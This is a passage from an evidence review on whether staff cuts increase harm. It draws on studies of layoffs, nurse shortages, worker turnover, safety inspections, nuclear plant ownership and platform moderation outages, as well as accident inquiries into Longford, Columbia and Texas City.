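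The type of injury doesn't show whether under-reporting explains the fall either. Workers hiding injuries would probably have hidden minor ones, so first-aid cases should have fallen more than serious cases. The researchers could not clearly attribute the fall to either group, but with so few injuries, they had little chance of seeing a pattern after splitting them in two.

Recorded injuries could also have fallen because there was less work to do. The analysis counted injured workers per quarter and did not adjust for hours worked. In 2009 a plant that was short of orders might have cut overtime or slowed production, giving the remaining workers fewer chances to get hurt. The poultry plants, by contrast, kept the same output with fewer people. If that difference matters, the two studies do not conflict, and a firm's production targets after a layoff may be a better indicator of danger than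 the number of people it dismissed.

Other features of the study could have hidden some harm. It covered only the quarter of the layoff, so it would have missed any later injuries. Several plants had made smaller cuts in the preceding months. Because every plant belonged to one company, workers at the comparison plants may also have feared for their jobs and changed their behaviour, which would shrink the estimated effect.

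Medical claims could help show whether recorded injuries fall after a layoff because workers are more careful or because they are reporting fewer of their injuries. If claims for cuts, burns and fractures held steady or rose while the company's injury log shrank, workers were probably hiding injuries, whereas a fall in both would probably mean that fewer workers were getting hurt. Elser and colleagues had insurance claims as well as the injury log but used the claims only to study mental health and prescriptions.

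### Timing and size

Sickness absence is harder to hide by keeping quiet, because an employer notices when someone does not turn up. *Organizational change and the risk of sickness absence* (Grønstad, Kjekshus and colleagues, 2019) followed 26,252 employees of a large Norwegian hospital from 2011 to 2016. It compared quarters in which a work unit lost at least 20 percent of its staff with stable quarters. *Why downsizing may increase sickness absence* (Grønstad and Bernstrøm, 2025) studied 19,173 employees at the same hospital and compared each person's absences at different times. Both studies examined absences of up to eight days, for which staff needed no doctor's certificate.

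| Quarter | Odds of a short absence, relative to a stable quarter (2019) | Change in the chance of a short absence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.67 | −4.5 percentage points |
| During the cut | 1.11 | +3.4 points |
| After the cut | 1.22 | +4.9 points |

Absence fell before the cut and rose once it began. Grønstad and colleagues suggest that staff on temporary contracts, about a third of the workforce, worried about renewal and came to work ill. As with hidden injuries, workers who fear for their jobs look healthier in the records than they are. A researcher who used the quarter before a cut as the baseline would therefore overstate the later rise. In the 2025 study, the chance of a short absence rose by 9.4 points from the quarter before a cut to the quarter after it, about twice the rise measured from a stable quarter.

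The extra absence is small compared with the loss of staff. In a unit that shrinks from 20 people to 16, an increase of 4.9 points means less than one additional person taking a short absence in the quarter. Longer absences did not rise significantly in either study. When units grew by at least 20 percent, the odds of a short absence fell to 0.77 during the expansion and 0.85 afterwards, which makes it less likely that every kind of upheaval increases sickness absence.

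Norwegian hospitals rarely lay people off. Instead, they let temporary contracts lapse, leave vacancies unfilled or transfer staff. The study's measure may also have counted units where several people resigned at once. The results are relevant to firms that shrink a team without announcing layoffs, though Norway's strong job protection probably made the cuts less frightening than they would be elsewhere.

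Grønstad and Bernstrøm also tried to find out why absence rises. Staff in shrinking units felt less committed to the organisation, and in the following quarter they had less control over their work, but they were no less clear about their responsibilities. Lower commitment accounted for only about 4 percent of the rise in absence after a cut. In the main analysis, control and clarity accounted for none of it. The researchers did not measure workload or job insecurity, the two most obvious possible causes. In a Finnish study from the recession of the early 1990s, which Frone and Blais summarise, four conditions together accounted for 49 percent of the link between downsizing and sickness absence: physical demands, job insecurity, workers' use of their skills and their say in decisions.

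The Finnish researchers also grouped cuts into those below 8 percent, from 8 to 18 percent, and above 18 percent. Larger cuts were associated with heavier physical work, more insecurity and less say in decisions. The Norwegian hospital studies can't show how harm varies with the size of a cut because they put every loss of 20 percent or more in one group.

Whether a cut falls in an employee's own department may matter as much as its size. In *Association of company downsizing with the risk of mental distress among employees*, Degerud, Marti and Sterud (2025) studied Norwegians who had no mental distress in one national survey and still had the same employer at the next. Downsizing at the company was associated with 57 percent higher odds of new distress. The odds were 78 percent higher when the cut was in the person's own department and 26 percent higher when it was elsewhere in the company,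 though the smaller figure could be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that cuts in other departments affect employees less is suggestive at best.

*The Health Externalities of Downsizing* (Ahammer, Grübl and Winter-Ebmer, 2020) used health-insurance records from Upper Austria to compare workers who kept their jobs through a mass layoff with workers whose firms had one roughly two to three years later. The average layoff removed only 8 percent of a firm's workforce. Over the next year and a half, the survivors spent 12.4 percent more days in hospital and received 2.4 percent more prescriptions. Both effects were largest at the end of that period, so Elser's single-quarter window would have missed most of the increase.

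The Austrian researchers attributed the effect to fear rather than workload, partly because it was stronger where unemployment was high and among workers whose spouses earned little. The published version, *Health Effects of Downsizing Survival* (Winter-Ebmer, Ahammer and Grübl, 2025), keeps that explanation. The harm fell on older, blue-collar and especially low-paid workers, while young, well-paid white-collar workers were "hardly affected". This suggests that a layoff would harm a software engineer's health less than a low-paid content reviewer's.

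*Layoffs in automobile manufacturing and mortality among remaining workers*, from 2026, covers 9,761 people who worked at three Michigan car plants between 1950 and 1980 and relates their later deaths to how often they had kept their jobs through layoffs. Non-white men with moderate exposure to layoffs had a death rate 35 percent higher than those with the least. There was no significant link for white men or for women. The link appeared in only one of three groups, so it needs confirmation. It also concerns deaths from any cause, not accidents at work. The Norwegian and Austrian papers of 2025 did not measure injuries either, so this newer research strengthens the case that layoffs harm the health of remaining workers but adds little about accident rates.

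### General layoffs and cuts to safety staff

Nearly all of these studies cover firms that cut workers of every kind, and they measure injury and illness among the workers who remained. When a platform lays off moderators, the people at risk are mostly its users. The findings are still relevant to the moderators who stay, because tired, frightened or absent moderators are likely to catch fewer problems. But none of the studies measured how having fewer people looking for hazards affects anyone other than the remaining workers.

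The evidence on reporting also applies to some incidents at technology firms better than others. In a factory, the injured worker usually decides whether anyone hears about the accident, but the victim of an online scam can complain no matter how frightened the moderators are. An engineer who finds a fault in their own work is much more like the injured worker.

A direct test would relate the number of safety professionals at a firm to its later injury rate. *Human resource management practices and organizational injury rates* (Turner, Barling and colleagues, 2021) shows what a reasonable design might look like. Independent observers audited management practices at 49 single-site organisations in the UK, and the researchers took each organisation's injury rates for the next two years from a national regulator, so neither measure depended on workers' answers to a questionnaire. But the audits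 covered hiring, training, appraisal, pay and empowerment (how much say workers had over their jobs), and did not count safety staff, so the study cannot show what happens when a firm employs fewer of them.

Of the five practices, only empowerment predicted fewer injuries. The study covered just 49 organisations, so it is weak evidence that the other four have no effect. The result fits well with the Finnish finding that workers had less say after larger cuts. Layoffs might raise injury rates by taking decisions away from the people who know the work, although neither study tracked every step from layoffs to injuries.

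Even a study that counted safety staff would be hard to interpret, because firms often hire them when the work is dangerous or after an accident. Controlling for industry helps, but one chemical works can still be more dangerous than another. A natural experiment can avoid this problem. Hospitals sometimes provide one, allowing researchers to compare nurse staffing with patient deaths.

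## Natural experiments with missing nurses, workers, inspectors and moderators

Hospitals tend to put more nurses where patients are sicker, which distorts any simple comparison of staffing and deaths. In 1994 the Danish government unintentionally gave researchers a way around this problem. It offered parents up to a year of paid leave for each child under nine, and hospitals and nursing homes lost thousands of nurses they could not replace.

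### Danish nurses on parental leave

Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, used the programme to estimate how much nurses affect patients. Almost all Danish nurses were women, and regulations reserved some of their work for licensed nurses. National pay agreements also stopped hospitals from outbidding one another for nurses. Employers could replace the nursing assistants who took leave, and few doctors took any, so the programme mainly reduced the number of nurses.

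Some of Denmark's 16 county-level areas employed more nurses with young children than others. The researchers used the make-up of each area's workforce in 1993 to predict how many nurses would go on leave, then used difference-in-differences to compare patients' health in areas expected to lose many nurses with that in areas expected to lose few.

Generous parental leave left hospitals with an estimated 15 percent fewer nurses and nursing homes with 10 percent fewer, according to Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021). The study it describes found that more heart-attack patients returned to hospital within 30 days. It found no evidence of extra deaths in hospitals, but deaths in nursing homes rose a lot. For every 1 percent fewer nurses, the yearly death rate there among people aged 85 and over rose by 1.9 percent.

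An earlier version of the paper, *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017), reports slightly different estimates and their uncertainty. The table converts these estimates into percentage points for an area with average losses.

| Outcome | Before the programme | Change, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home deaths, as a share of everyone aged 85 and over | 7.8% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
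| All deaths among people aged 85 and over | 16.0% | +0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
| Hospital patients readmitted within 30 days | 16.9% | +3.5 (1.0 to 6.1) |
| Heart-attack patients who died within a year | 24.1% | −0.2 (−4.0 to 3.6) |

Total deaths, in the second row, rose almost as much as deaths in nursing homes, so most of the increase came from additional deaths rather than from people dying in nursing homes instead of in hospital or at home. Deaths are also recorded whether or not a nurse noticed that anything was wrong.

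The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because its interval runs from about 17 percent fewer deaths among heart-attack patients to 15 percent more, so a substantial rise remains possible. All the estimates also come from only 16 areas, and intervals based on so few tend to be too narrow.

Friedrich and Hackmann think the harm was greater in nursing homes because they had so few doctors. Danish nursing homes had about 300 nurses for every doctor, while hospitals had about three. A nurse in a nursing home was therefore often the only professional likely to notice that a resident needed hospital treatment. After the programme began, fewer of the sickest residents went to hospital, and more died of heart, circulatory and lung diseases that a hospital could have treated. Friedrich explains in Kellogg Insight's *Nursing Shortages Cause Real Harm to Patients. Policymakers Should Pay Attention*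 (2021) that nurses under time pressure monitor patients less carefully.

This is the clearest evidence so far that losing the people who watch for trouble can increase serious harm. It also indicates that the danger is greatest where colleagues are least able to make up for the loss, as in nursing homes. Losing the only investigator who understands a type of fraud is closer to that case than losing a moderator whose decisions several other people check, which is more like losing a hospital nurse.

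Hospitals also adapted in ways that nursing homes may not have been able to. They postponed new technologies, sent non-urgent patients to less affected hospitals and coordinated leave to avoid having too many nurses away at once. A technology firm that had lost safety staff could similarly protect itself by delaying launches.

The later results depend on the denominator. From 1997 to 2000, the death rate among nursing-home residents remained high, but nursing-home deaths as a share of all people aged 85 and over returned to their old level. Fewer old people were living in nursing homes by then, partly because some had died and others had found care elsewhere, so the drop in that share doesn't show that the harm had ended. The death rate among residents could exaggerate the harm, since healthier residents were probably the ones most able to move out.

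Nurses took parental leave because they had young children, not because a manager had judged them the easiest to lose, as can happen in a layoff. Their colleagues also had no reason to fear dismissal, so fear cannot explain the deaths, though it may explain the ill health of Austrian layoff survivors. Patients can therefore come to harm simply because too few people are looking after them.

A firm that chose carefully whom to lay off might do less damage than the Danish programme. But a layoff would cause fear as well as a shortage of staff, and laid-off workers rarely have the right to return that the Danish nurses had.

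How quickly staff are lost may also matter. Friedrich and Hackmann cite a study of nurses' strikes in New York State by Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner, who found a large increase in hospital deaths among heart-attack patients. Strikes remove many nurses at once, which gives a hospital little time to adapt. However, the two countries' hospitals also differ in many other ways.

### Workers who quit after payday

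Losing ordinary workers can also cause harm, even if every safety check stays in place. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2020) studied 45.7 million mobile devices made at one factory in China. It traced each device to the week and assembly line that produced it, and counted how many needed repair or replacement over at least the next four years.

Payday was the outside cause of changes in turnover here. Workers who wanted to quit usually waited for their monthly pay, so the average assembly line lost 2.9 percent of its workers in the week before the pay week and 9.3 percent in the week after it. The factory quickly hired replacements and kept the lines almost fully staffed.

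Devices from the weeks after payday were 10.2 percent more likely to fail than devices from the weeks before it. To isolate the effect of turnover, the researchers used payday as an instrumental variable, something that changes turnover but should not affect failures in any other way. They estimated that each additional percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74 to 0.79 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent. The published version, *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022), reports the same estimates. At that rate, the 6.4-point difference in turnover would raise failures by about 5 percent, which is only about half of the 10.2 percent gap.

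Payday might also have affected quality directly, for example if the most skilled workers were the most likely to leave after it. The researchers also looked at the other weeks of the month and compared assembly lines with higher and lower turnover in the same week, since a faulty batch of components would have affected all of those lines. Lines with more turnover still produced more devices that failed. The effect was 0.2 to 0.4 percent per percentage point of turnover, about a quarter to a half as large as the payday estimate.

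Customers did not know whether their device was made in a week when many workers left, so they had no reason to report its faults more or less often. This makes the repair records more reliable than injury logs.

Every device that failed had passed the factory's tests. Workers placed each one in a machine that signalled a pass or a fail, so the tests didn't depend on an experienced inspector. Some faults, such as slightly weak soldering, appeared only after months of bending and dropping. The company monitored quality closely but had not known that turnover affected it. A software firm that lays off engineers and keeps its automated tests could likewise miss a decline in quality that the tests weren't designed to detect.

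Moon and colleagues also measured workload, which allows a rough comparison between two of the theories about staff cuts. A 50 percent increase in output per worker raised the failure rate by 0.4 to 0.9 percent, about as much as one percentage point of turnover. At this factory, losing experienced people raised failures far more than increasing workloads did. New recruits filled the vacancies but didn't restore quality immediately. The researchers say in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Employee Turnover Costs More Than You Think* that a firm may replace people quickly without replacing the team.

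The damage was moderate, however. Even in the weeks after payday, when lines lost almost a tenth of their workers, turnover raised failures by only 7 to 8 percent compared with no turnover. Assembly jobs are standardised so that newcomers can learn them quickly. Losing a tenth of the engineers who understand complicated software might do more damage, particularly if the firm didn't replace them, but this study can't show how much more.

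### Inspectors chosen by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. This was close to the reverse of cutting safety staff at random, which researchers can hardly ask firms to do. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not chosen.

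Choosing inspection sites at random matters because inspectors, like new safety staff, usually arrive after an accident or a complaint. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year even if nobody intervenes, which can make a useless inspection look effective. A platform that hires safety staff in a crisis may likewise credit them with a drop in incidents that would have happened anyway.

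In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent (significant at the 5 percent level) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent (significant at the 1 percent level). Costs fell more than injuries did, perhaps because inspections prevented the more serious ones. The reduction lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment.

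The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that employers must keep, because inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them. An inspection could therefore raise recorded injuries even while making the workplace safer. Levine gave an extreme example from the late 1980s, when reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An inspection doesn't change anyone's incentive to file a compensation claim. Some injured workers never file, but that affects the comparison only if inspections change how many file.

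The Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence "moderate" because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn workplaces to inspect. They had to pick the comparison firms themselves, by industry, region and size, so the study was not quite a randomised trial. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

The same three researchers later studied a real lottery that selected workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the trial, which covered 13,251 unusually hazardous US workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result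 just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

That 3 percent figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and, within three years, had visited about a quarter of those the lottery had passed over. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction that is very close to the Californian figure. But the 3 percent estimate deserves at least as much weight, because the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced it.

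Inspectors are the closest match in these studies to a separate safety team, because they look for hazards in other people's work and produce nothing themselves. The trials therefore support the idea that oversight prevents harm rather than just recording it. They also suggest that an ordinary inspection has a modest effect, about 3 to 10 percent.

A firm that abolished its own safety team could lose more than that, because the trials measured only the effect of one additional visit. Every workplace in the comparison group still knew that an inspector might come, and Levine acknowledged that the method could not measure the effect of that threat. Abolishing inspections would remove the threat too. However, government inspectors can fine a firm but its own employees cannot, so an internal team might have less influence to lose.

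Harm might also take time to appear after a team is gone. If the improvements from one visit last five years, a workplace that stops receiving visits will keep some of the benefit for years. This delay fits Reason's theory of latent failures.

Where inspectors go may matter as much as how many there are. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better. A firm could in principle cut its safety staff by a third and still prevent more harm than before if it moved the rest to its most dangerous products. But it would need to know which products those were, and the cuts may remove the staff who know.

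### Nuclear plants under new owners

Pressure to cut costs doesn't always make a dangerous business less safe. When the United States deregulated its electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had been able to recover their costs through the prices they charged. The new owners had to make a profit at market prices, and critics feared that they would neglect safety.

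In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. She found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In her summary of the research, she reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns or changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare.

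Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, so the reactors were running more of the time and there were more hours in which something could go wrong. If the number of events fell while running time rose, the incident rate per hour of operation fell by even more.

Hausman's explanation is that an accident was expensive for the new owners. A reactor costs little to run once built, so every day offline meant a large loss of profit. The owners therefore had good reason to improve maintenance and management.

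Other researchers doubt that safety improved by much. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign of the decline in safety that critics of deregulation had predicted.

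Hausman compares types of owner, not levels of staffing. The study would be a strong argument that staff cuts are harmless if the new owners had made big ones, but an owner could have cut office jobs and spent more on maintenance, or kept everyone and managed them better. To tell which happened, researchers would need the number of maintenance and safety workers at each reactor before and after its sale.

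One company's layoffs can't settle the question, as a later example shows. In 2013 Entergy, which had bought the Vermont Yankee plant, planned to cut about 800 of its 15,000 jobs, including 30 at the plant, according to Vermont Public's *Vermont Yankee To Lay Off 30 Workers* (2013). Local critics expected safety to suffer, and an Entergy vice-president disputed that. The cuts came about a decade after most of the sales, so they are weak evidence of how the new owners first staffed their reactors. Vermont Yankee has since closed, and Hausman warned that her findings might not hold at a plant near closure, because its owner has less future profit to protect.

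She also stressed that the improvement probably depended on a strict regulator with the power to shut a plant down. None of her measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that a plant with fewer minor events was also less likely to have a disaster.

Technology firms have similar incentives for some kinds of incident. An outage stops a platform from selling advertisements, so even an owner cutting costs has reason to keep the engineers who prevent outages. Users bear most of the losses from fraud, and the firm may even earn money from scammers' advertisements. By Hausman's reasoning, a firm under financial pressure is likely to protect itself well against outages but much less well against fraud, unless a regulator or court makes it pay for the fraud.

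### Wikipedia without its anti-vandalism bot

The English-language Wikipedia relies on both volunteers and software to undo vandalism. In the first half of 2011, one of its most active anti-vandalism programs, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compares what happened to edits during these outages and while the bot was running.

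Bad edits stayed up almost twice as long while the bot was down. A significantly smaller share of the edits from those periods was undone at first, but volunteers and other programs eventually removed the bad ones, and did so "at a far slower rate".

A final count of vandalism that Wikipedia failed to remove would therefore have shown almost no damage from the outages, although readers would have noticed a difference. If 100 people an hour open a defaced article, 10 of them see the vandalism if it stays up for 6 minutes, and 20 see it if it stays up for 12. The number of bad edits is the same in both cases, so for a platform, views of harmful posts are a better measure of harm than the number of posts it eventually removes.

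The outages are a fairly clean natural experiment as long as vandalism didn't cause them. They are less useful as a model of a layoff, because Wikipedia lost software rather than people, its workers were volunteers with no jobs to lose, and no outage lasted long. The volunteers might have become exhausted if they had needed to do the bot's work for a year. Geiger and Halfaker measured how quickly and how often Wikipedia removed bad edits, but not how those edits affected readers.

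### Reviewers sent home in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send most of their human reviewers home, and both companies relied more on software for several months. Neither company had chosen the timing or dismissed the reviewers, so this is one of the few cases in which a platform lost much of its human review for reasons unrelated to its finances or rules.

YouTube let its software remove more videos without waiting for human review, and accepted that this would cause more mistakes. In the second quarter of 2020 it removed far more videos than in the first. Uploaders appealed more often, and YouTube restored a larger share of the appealed videos. Both changes are consistent with the software removing many harmless videos along with the harmful ones.

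The number of removals alone doesn't show whether users were safer. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 videos and are right about 900 of them. Software then removes 2,000 and is right about 1,200. Users are safer because 300 more harmful videos have been removed, but wrongful removals have risen from 100 to 800. If harmful uploads doubled over the same period, users could be less safe despite the additional removals.

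Facebook took action on more hate speech, partly because it had improved its software, but on less material about suicide and self-harm, and on less child sexual exploitation material on Instagram, which it owns. Reviewers could not easily handle such sensitive material at home, and the software depended on their decisions to find more examples. A firm's total removals could therefore rise while its protection against some of the worst harms weakened.

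Facebook also had too few reviewers to offer its usual appeals, so it restored fewer posts on appeal. In isolation, that drop would look like an improvement in accuracy. YouTube continued to hear appeals, and its reversals showed the extra mistakes. Appeal reversals are therefore useful for judging a platform's accuracy only if users could still appeal.

The main weakness of the 2020 episode is that much else changed at the same time. People spent more time online, false claims about the virus spread, and almost every large platform lost reviewers, leaving no unaffected platform for comparison. Both companies also changed how their software worked during those months. The episode is good evidence that the software of 2020 could not fully replace reviewers, but it does not reliably show how much additional harm users suffered. It also cannot settle whether Meta's software can replace reviewers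 in 2026, because that software is much newer.

### Harm, detection and the people who left

The table compares the studies by who or what changed and by whether that change could itself have affected the records.

| Evidence | What changed | Main outcome | Could the change have distorted the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and Hackmann | Fewer nurses, who treat patients and also watch over them | Deaths and readmissions | Very unlikely for deaths |
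| Moon and colleagues | More turnover among assembly workers, with the same automatic tests | Repairs and replacements | Very unlikely |
| Levine and colleagues | More visits from government inspectors | Compensation claims | Unlikely |
| Hausman | New owners, with no measure of staffing | Malfunctions, fires and enforcement actions | Possibly, for enforcement actions |
| Geiger and Halfaker | No anti-vandalism bot | Speed and share of removals | Yes, since the bot was one of the detectors |
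| YouTube and Facebook in 2020 | Far fewer human reviewers | Removals and appeals | Yes, since reviewers handled both |

The studies with the best measures of harm took place in hospitals, factories and other workplaces. Studies of online platforms mostly measured enforcement, which depends on the people or software that went missing. None of the studies examined a cut in a technology firm's safety staff and measured harm in a way that the cut could not distort.

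The aluminium-company study by Elser and colleagues relied on workers' own reports of injuries, while the Danish study counted patients' deaths, so their results don't contradict each other.

The effects also differ too much in kind to average. A 10 percent loss of nurses lasted for years and, at the published rate, raised deaths among the oldest nursing-home residents by about 19 percent. A single inspection lowered injuries by less than half that percentage. The Danish figure comes from very frail people who depended on a nurse to notice that they were ill, and most platform users depend much less on moderators. Children and people at risk of suicide may be closer to the nursing-home residents, so an average across all users could hide serious harm to a few.

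A strike by content moderators could provide the missing test of how losing safety staff affects harm on a platform, much as the nurses' strikes did for hospitals. It would remove safety staff suddenly and leave most engineers and products in place. Researchers would need people not on strike to check random samples of what users saw before and during the strike, so that the measure of harm did not depend on the absent moderators. They would also need to compare the results with those from a platform without a strike.

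The sample would have to be large because most of what people see on a platform is harmless. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break the rules, and that a strike raises this by a fifth, to 12. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, researchers would have to check about 430,000 views from before the strike and the same number from during it. They could check fewer if they concentrated on the kinds of post most likely to be harmful. Either way, they would need the platform's own viewing records, which outsiders rarely get.

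## What accident inquiries found about staff cuts and lost knowledge

Official inquiries try to explain how a particular staffing decision led to a particular disaster. Statistical studies rarely do this, though they can estimate the average harm from losing staff. Investigators interview the people involved, read memos from years earlier, and separate the causes of an accident from its background. That last step matters here because most large organisations have cut staff at some point, and an inquiry can mention the cuts without finding that they caused the accident.

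### Engineers who left the Longford gas plant

Esso's plant at Longford supplied most of the natural gas in the Australian state of Victoria. Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne in 1992, according to Clarke (2000) in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*. Each team worked 12-hour shifts under one supervisor and had to contact Melbourne for engineering advice. From 1993 to 1997 Esso also changed the roles of its operators and maintenance workers.

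On 25 September 1998, pumps that sent warm oil through part of the Longford plant stopped, and operators failed to restart them. Without the oil, some equipment became so cold that its steel turned brittle. Operators then let warm oil back into a frozen heat exchanger, which cracked and released gas and liquid that caught fire. Two employees died and eight suffered serious injuries. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and cost about A$1.3 billion.

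The state's Royal Commission concluded that the ultimate cause was Esso's failure to give employees the knowledge they needed to deal with such an event, and it traced their ignorance to poor training. The commission also found that moving the engineers had reduced the amount and quality of supervision, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster*. Lloyd's Market Association's *Longford Gas Plant* (2025) explains that, because of the move, operators lost easy access to the engineers' expertise and the engineers came to understand less about how the plant ran.

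The engineers' transfer to Melbourne plausibly contributed to the explosion. The plant ran abnormally for a long time that day, and an engineer on site might have warned operators that cold steel can shatter when it warms suddenly. But good training could have taught operators about this danger even with the engineers in Melbourne.

The Commission was more cautious about the role of cost control. Esso had not carried out a hazard and operability study, a systematic search for what can go wrong in each part of a plant, on the unit that failed. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) quotes the Commission's view that cost control, insofar as it explained the missing study and the engineers' transfer, "may have been a contributing factor". The Commission said it could establish no more than that. The website criticises this finding as too lenient, and reports that Esso cut 224 jobs, or 16 percent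 of its workforce, between 1992 and 1998 and halved its maintenance staff. These figures don't show whether anyone in those 224 jobs would have recognised the danger.

### Columbia and the shrinking shuttle workforce

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier, and hot gas entered through the damage as the shuttle returned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes workforce figures for the shuttle programme over the preceding decade.

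| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

More than four-fifths of the staff cuts had happened by 1997. NASA ended its downsizing in 2000, after its leaders concluded from studies that the cuts had gone too far. In 1996, it also began handing shuttle operations, including some safety inspections, to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones moved into management roles.

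The clearest link between this upheaval and the accident involves a small group of Boeing engineers who used a computer model called Crater to estimate how much debris could damage the shuttle. Boeing was moving their work from Huntington Beach in California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In a risk assessment in October 2002, the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the danger to missions until the end of 2003. NASA and United Space Alliance wrote a plan to manage the transition but did not complete it, and the replacements' training was uneven.

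Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from Huntington Beach, California. They used the Crater model to assess the foam strike, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. In their briefing slides, they told managers that Crater tended to overstate damage. The more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach still had the necessary knowledge, but they no longer took part in the work, and nobody asked them for help. Safety staff did not intervene.

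Better analysis might not have saved the crew of the space shuttle Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had decided the foam strike was a maintenance problem long before any analysis began. The managers also refused a request for images of the wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's formal statement of organisational causes listed years of limited resources, schedule pressure, reliance on past success and barriers to communication. The statement did not name staff cuts, but the Board wrote elsewhere that they had removed experience that once supported NASA's safety oversight. John Logsdon, a member of the Board, told PBS that cutting the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 percent had left "too little margin".

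The cut most similar to a cut in safety staff was at Kennedy Space Center, which prepared shuttles for launch and had reduced its mandatory government inspections by more than 80 percent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the weaknesses in quality checks could contribute to a future accident, but called them unrelated to the loss of Columbia.

The safety organisation's lack of independence is a more likely cause. The shuttle programme paid for the safety services that were supposed to check it, and its manager had a safety staff of one. One official in Houston represented the space centre, the programme and headquarters at important safety reviews, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. During Columbia's flight, safety staff at the key meetings were "largely silent".

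But this problem existed before most of the cuts. The inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had also described a silent safety system, and government auditors criticised the same funding arrangement in 1990. The cuts and contracting of the 1990s therefore can't have created the weakness, but the Board believed they made an already poor system weaker and more complicated.

### Six years of cuts at Texas City

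On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed out of the top of an old vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with the oil company Amoco. Soon afterward, in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. Much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*, and the cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the training staff.

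Two of these cuts directly affected the restart. The refinery merged control rooms, which left one board operator, who runs equipment from the control room, with the work of two. Managers gave that operator more to do in 2003. A hazard review had recommended two board operators for every startup, but the refinery did not follow it. The refinery also cut the central training staff from 28 people in 1998 to 8 in 2004 and replaced much of the teaching with computer courses. Operators received no effective training for abnormal situations.

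The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists insufficient staffing, fatigue and inadequate training among the failings in the startup, along with faulty instruments and a poor control-room display. On the day of the explosion, nobody with both technical training and experience of the unit helped the operators. A second board operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower and none was leaving, but the first operator might also have noticed the problem if the level gauge had worked.

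Some of the harm came from saving money on equipment and buildings, and staffing does not explain why so many people died. All 15 people killed were in or near temporary trailers, some only 121 feet from the vent system. BP had considered replacing that system, which dated from the 1950s, but decided against it partly because of the cost.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP "left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe". BP replied that its own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a critical factor or immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Both statements can be true because the immediate cause was an overfilled tower, but the cuts had removed people who might have stopped it from overflowing.

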